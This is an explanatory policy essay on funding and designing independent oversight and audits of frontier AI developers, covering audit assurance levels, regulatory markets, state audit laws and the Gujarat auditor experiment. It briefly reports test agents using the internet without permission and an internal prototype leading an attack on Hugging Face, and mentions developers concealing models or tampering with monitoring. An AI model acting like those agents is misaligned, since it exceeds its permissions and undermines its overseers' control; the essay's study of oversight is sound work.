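So far, the agreements partly support the defenders' reply. OpenAI still has a committee with the power to stop a release, and the committee says it has used that power. But no agreement can make members use their powers, and there is no public evidence that anyone on the committee tried to stop the July tests.

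### Who would pay for independent oversight?

Just Security published a more ambitious proposal by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The essay argues that companies drop their commitments when it suits them, while governments overreach, as Gabon did when it suspended Facebook and TikTok. It therefore proposes that oversight boards, watchdogs, university laboratories and councils of users share the work of oversight, independently of both companies and governments.

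The essay uses Meta's Oversight Board as an imperfect model for AI oversight. The board's rulings on individual cases bind the company, but its broader recommendations do not. Meta chose many of the first members, and the board now recruits its own members. For AI, the essay proposes bodies that can make binding decisions, choose their members without the company's involvement, and look for risks before anyone is hurt.

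The comparison with Meta has limits. A user whose post disappears knows about it and can appeal, so Meta's Oversight Board can rely largely on appeals to learn of problems. People outside an AI developer cannot appeal against a safety test they have never heard of, so an AI oversight board would need a right to inspect internal records. The essay does not explain how the board would get that right.

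The other difficulty is funding, because Meta is the only contributor to the trust that pays for its board. According to the essay, this has not compromised the board's independence, but an industry-wide fund would be preferable, similar to those that have helped to expand internet access. Such a fund would not need to be large. If developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion each paid 0.1% of their revenue, the fund would receive $100 million a year, slightly more than the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute.

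If contributions were voluntary, a company could stop paying whenever it disliked a finding. A handful of developers could probably overcome the free-rider problem, as Olson would have predicted, but they would have little reason to pay for criticism unless it helped them avoid something worse, such as regulation. Paying for that reason would again raise the concern about ethics washing.

Foundations could fund the body instead, but it would then depend on a few large donors, as some advocacy groups already do. Taxpayers could also fund it, but politicians could then cut its budget if it embarrassed them.

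A compulsory levy is probably the best of these options. Legislators could set the rate in law and let the oversight body choose its own members and spend the money, so that neither a developer nor a minister could punish it for a single report. Developers would still lobby over the rate, and the body would still depend partly on the state, because only a legislature could make developers pay the levy and open their records.

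## Independent auditors and who pays them

An oversight board with the right to inspect a developer's records would still need people who can understand them. In finance, an outside auditor compares a company's published accounts with its private books and reports what it finds. An independent auditor of an AI developer would compare the developer's safety claims with its internal records in the same way. Illinois has made such audits compulsory, and California is preparing for them. But in most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor.

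### What an audit covers that a test does not

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor's work as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against outside standards. Both tasks require information that developers do not publish, such as incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and interviews with staff.

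Testing a model is only a small part of an audit. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, it learned how well the model could break into a network, but it could not learn from the test whether OpenAI had followed its own release procedure or which other models OpenAI's staff were using.

An accurate test can give the wrong impression of a company in at least four ways, according to Brundage and colleagues:

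- The developer has riskier models than the one tested, such as internal prototypes or versions built for a single customer.
- The model stays the same but its settings change, for example when the developer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that takes many steps on its own.
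- The public product is well defended, but the model's weights are easy to steal, and a thief can run them without the safeguards.

An internal prototype led the attack on Hugging Face, so even a perfect audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed it. An auditor would therefore also look at the developer's computers. If the company's declared projects account for only part of the computing power it used, it may have trained a model it did not disclose.

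The Midas Project did not have OpenAI's internal records in their February dispute. An auditor could have read those records and published a conclusion without releasing them. This arrangement largely addresses developers' reasonable fear that full openness would expose trade secrets or help attackers.

### How much an audit can rule out

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels so that readers know how far to trust an audit's conclusions. The dates are forecasts from January 2026.

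| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model, and some internal information about it | Undisclosed models, gaps between paperwork and practice, any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
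| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, internal communications about safety, major decisions as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus surprise inspections, tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

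The costs are loose estimates, and Brundage and colleagues assumed that significant investment would begin soon when they set the dates for levels 3 and 4. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. By their account, one of the first level 1 audits was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Level 4 is for purposes such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

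The alert that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, illustrates how these levels differ. A level 1 audit would almost certainly have missed it. A level 2 auditor who asked about past incidents might have learned that test agents had used the internet without permission in May, but perhaps not until months later. A level 3 auditor, who reviews major decisions as the company makes them, could have asked that week why the test was still running. Level 3 was therefore the most likely to have helped, but Brundage and colleagues did not expect anyone to manage it before 2027.

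Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models or could do so, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Compulsory audits would bring these organisations customers. That is a reason to get a second opinion on the costs and dates, though not to reject the proposal.

### Private regulators with a government licence

In that scheme, auditors check developers against standards that mostly come from others. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would go further and let private organisations do much of the regulating. Their system has five steps:

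1. The government decides what outcomes it wants. It can set a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for licences, and have to demonstrate that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. The law requires AI developers, and companies such as banks that use AI, to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator.
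4. The private regulator writes detailed rules, monitors its customers and penalises violations. It might also invent new tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's automated decisions.
5. The government audits the private regulators against the outcomes it set, and makes rules to keep competition between them honest.

Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets to address two problems. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislatures and agencies cannot turn legal requirements into technical ones fast enough. Governments have responded by leaving the details to industry standards bodies, which creates a second problem, a democratic deficit. Many of the details are choices about values, such as how much risk to people's health or to economic stability to accept in return for more efficiency, and voters cannot hold a standards body to account for them.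 In a regulatory market, elected governments would choose the goals and private regulators would compete to find the best methods. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which might spare developers some duplicated work.

Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the private regulators' customers. Hadfield and Clark do not think their model suits every case, and catastrophic risk looks like one of the harder ones, because the government has to judge the private regulators by results. A government can count how often a hiring tool rejects women, but catastrophes are too rare for it to learn much about a regulator by counting them.

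Suppose the customers of a careless regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the customers of a careful one have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the careless regulator has about a 95% chance of a clean record (0.99^5), and the careful one has a 99.5% chance. To tell them apart, officials would have to examine their methods, which takes expertise that governments were already short of. Officials would have fewer organisations to examine, which would help somewhat. But if developers can choose their regulator, the careless one may attract more of them.

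### What the law requires so far

SB 53 passed without its proposed audit requirement. Three state laws have dealt with auditing since then, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes all three.

| State | Measure | What it provides on audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | SB 53, 2025 | Nothing |
| New York | RAISE Act | Apparently nothing |
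| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, July 2026 | Major frontier developers must have an independent audit every year |
| California | SB 813, September 2026 | A framework for independent organisations that assess AI models |
| California | AB 1405, September 2026 | A state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity |
| California | Assure Act, a bill introduced in December 2026 | Would place outside auditors inside developers |

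CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office called the two September laws the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors, but the California laws seem only to regulate auditors and begin to define who counts as one, despite the CBS headline. California's register of auditors does not have to be fully operating until 1 January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

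Europe has a weaker requirement. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who sign the EU's code of practice must undergo independent evaluations, but only if they can find qualified assessors.

The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, by Ziosi and colleagues, recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem," make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

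According to the report, one of the early decisions that will shape the law for years is how detailed developers' safety frameworks must be. This matters to auditors because even an auditor with access to all of a developer's files will struggle to show that the developer broke a vague promise.

The newest proposal is the Assure Act, which California lawmakers had introduced by 7 December. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes independent auditors "stationed inside" the companies that build the most advanced models, which sounds closest to level 3. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. Covering development would address a gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. State officials could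 halt a model's training in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

The Assure Act is only a bill, and SB 53's history suggests that audit requirements are among the first provisions cut when a bill needs votes. OpenAI's recent request for stricter rules in California might improve the Act's chances if the company meant rules like these.

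### When the audited company pays

An auditor paid the same fee whatever it concludes still has a conflict of interest, because it may expect a lenient report to bring in next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop accounting fraud, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. After Enron, the United States set up a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

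Rules in other industries treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Such a limit would be hard to apply to AI. An auditor that worked only for leading developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each one's share below 15%, which would mean auditing most of the industry.

A developer that hires its own reviewers can decide what they examine. METR and Redwood Research, for example, agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked in the Hugging Face breach. They may report their findings honestly and still leave out what a regulator most wants to know.

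Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry. Insurers have a reason to want thorough audits, because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these options because, they say, there is little evidence about how well they work. They do insist that at level 3 the money must come from someone other than the developer.

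### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and reported the results to the regulator.

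This system's formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

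The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random and changed four things:

- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
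- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

For the accuracy pay, the researchers scored each reading as

*(auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-check readings*

and then averaged the scores across pollutants. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the back-checker agreed.

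The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the researchers also sent the same colleges to a sample of these plants to compare honesty under both systems.

| Late in the second year | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings reported just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
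| Particle readings that back-checks found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

At plants that hired their own auditor, audits put only 7% of particle readings over the limit for fine particles in chimney gas, while back-checks put 59% over it. An auditor inventing a number could conveniently choose one just under the limit, meaning between 75% and 100% of it, because it would look legal without looking suspiciously clean.

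The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the 39% in the table shows that some auditors were still making up numbers. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. So the improvement came from stopping clients from rewarding auditors for a good result, not from finding more honest auditors.

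Plants with assigned auditors also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

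The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Some separate evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped, since assigned auditors' pollution readings jumped just as it began. The researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They warn that the effects might fade over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors, and that the results may not apply to other industries.

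The study convinced Gujarat's regulator to change its rules. Since 2015 they have required random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, which helped fund the research, reports that the new scheme cited the study.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Level 2 audits of ten developers would cost perhaps $10 million a year, about a ninth of the British institute's budget. But developers would still have leverage over auditors because they control access, and Gujarat's factories had much less of this leverage. A pollution auditor needs about a day at the plant and some sampling equipment, while an AI auditor needs months of cooperation from the company's engineers, who can delay or withhold help. Lawmakers would therefore have to guarantee access as well as payment. Brundage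 and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors can.

Random assignment needs enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time outside the developers on assessing the safety of frontier AI. Many of their organisations specialise, with Apollo Research concentrating on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a simple lottery could choose an auditor without the expertise a particular audit requires. It would be better to draw a lead auditor at random from the qualified candidates and let it hire specialists. Even with only three candidates, this would stop a developer from picking the one it expects to be most lenient. Assignments could also last several years, since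 Duflo and colleagues think longer ones may work better where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI because they need a right answer. Gujarat's limits were numbers, and a second team could measure the same chimney two weeks later. For AI, Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has yet agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria. A second team could still check many facts by rerunning a test on the same saved version of a model, counting incidents in the logs, or confirming that managers approved a release before it happened. But it could not back-check an opinion that a company's safety culture is sound. If auditors earned bonuses for agreeing with a second such opinion, they would have an incentive to guess what the other team would write.

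Audits would also need to be backed by serious penalties. They make violations more likely to be detected, but California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would leave most developers in the same position as Gujarat's mild offenders, whose pollution hardly changed.

The movement of staff between employers may be the hardest problem to solve. Gujarat's back-checkers came from colleges that never audited the plants in the experiment, so they had little reason to please either the plants or the auditors. AI has no such separate group of experts, as the Carnegie report's list of contributors illustrates. Of the 18 lead writers, co-writers and advisers it names, six are listed as having changed employers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers'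 reports under SB 53. The other three went to a research institute or a grant-maker.

Nothing suggests that any of them slanted the report to suit a future employer, and they were advising on policy, not auditing anyone. But if people who write about verifying developers change jobs this readily, auditors probably will too. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient, even if a central fund pays for the audit.

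Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees of developers help with narrow technical tasks. A two-year cooling-off period would put some distance between auditors and their former colleagues, but it would also exclude some of the few hundred people who already know how to do the work.
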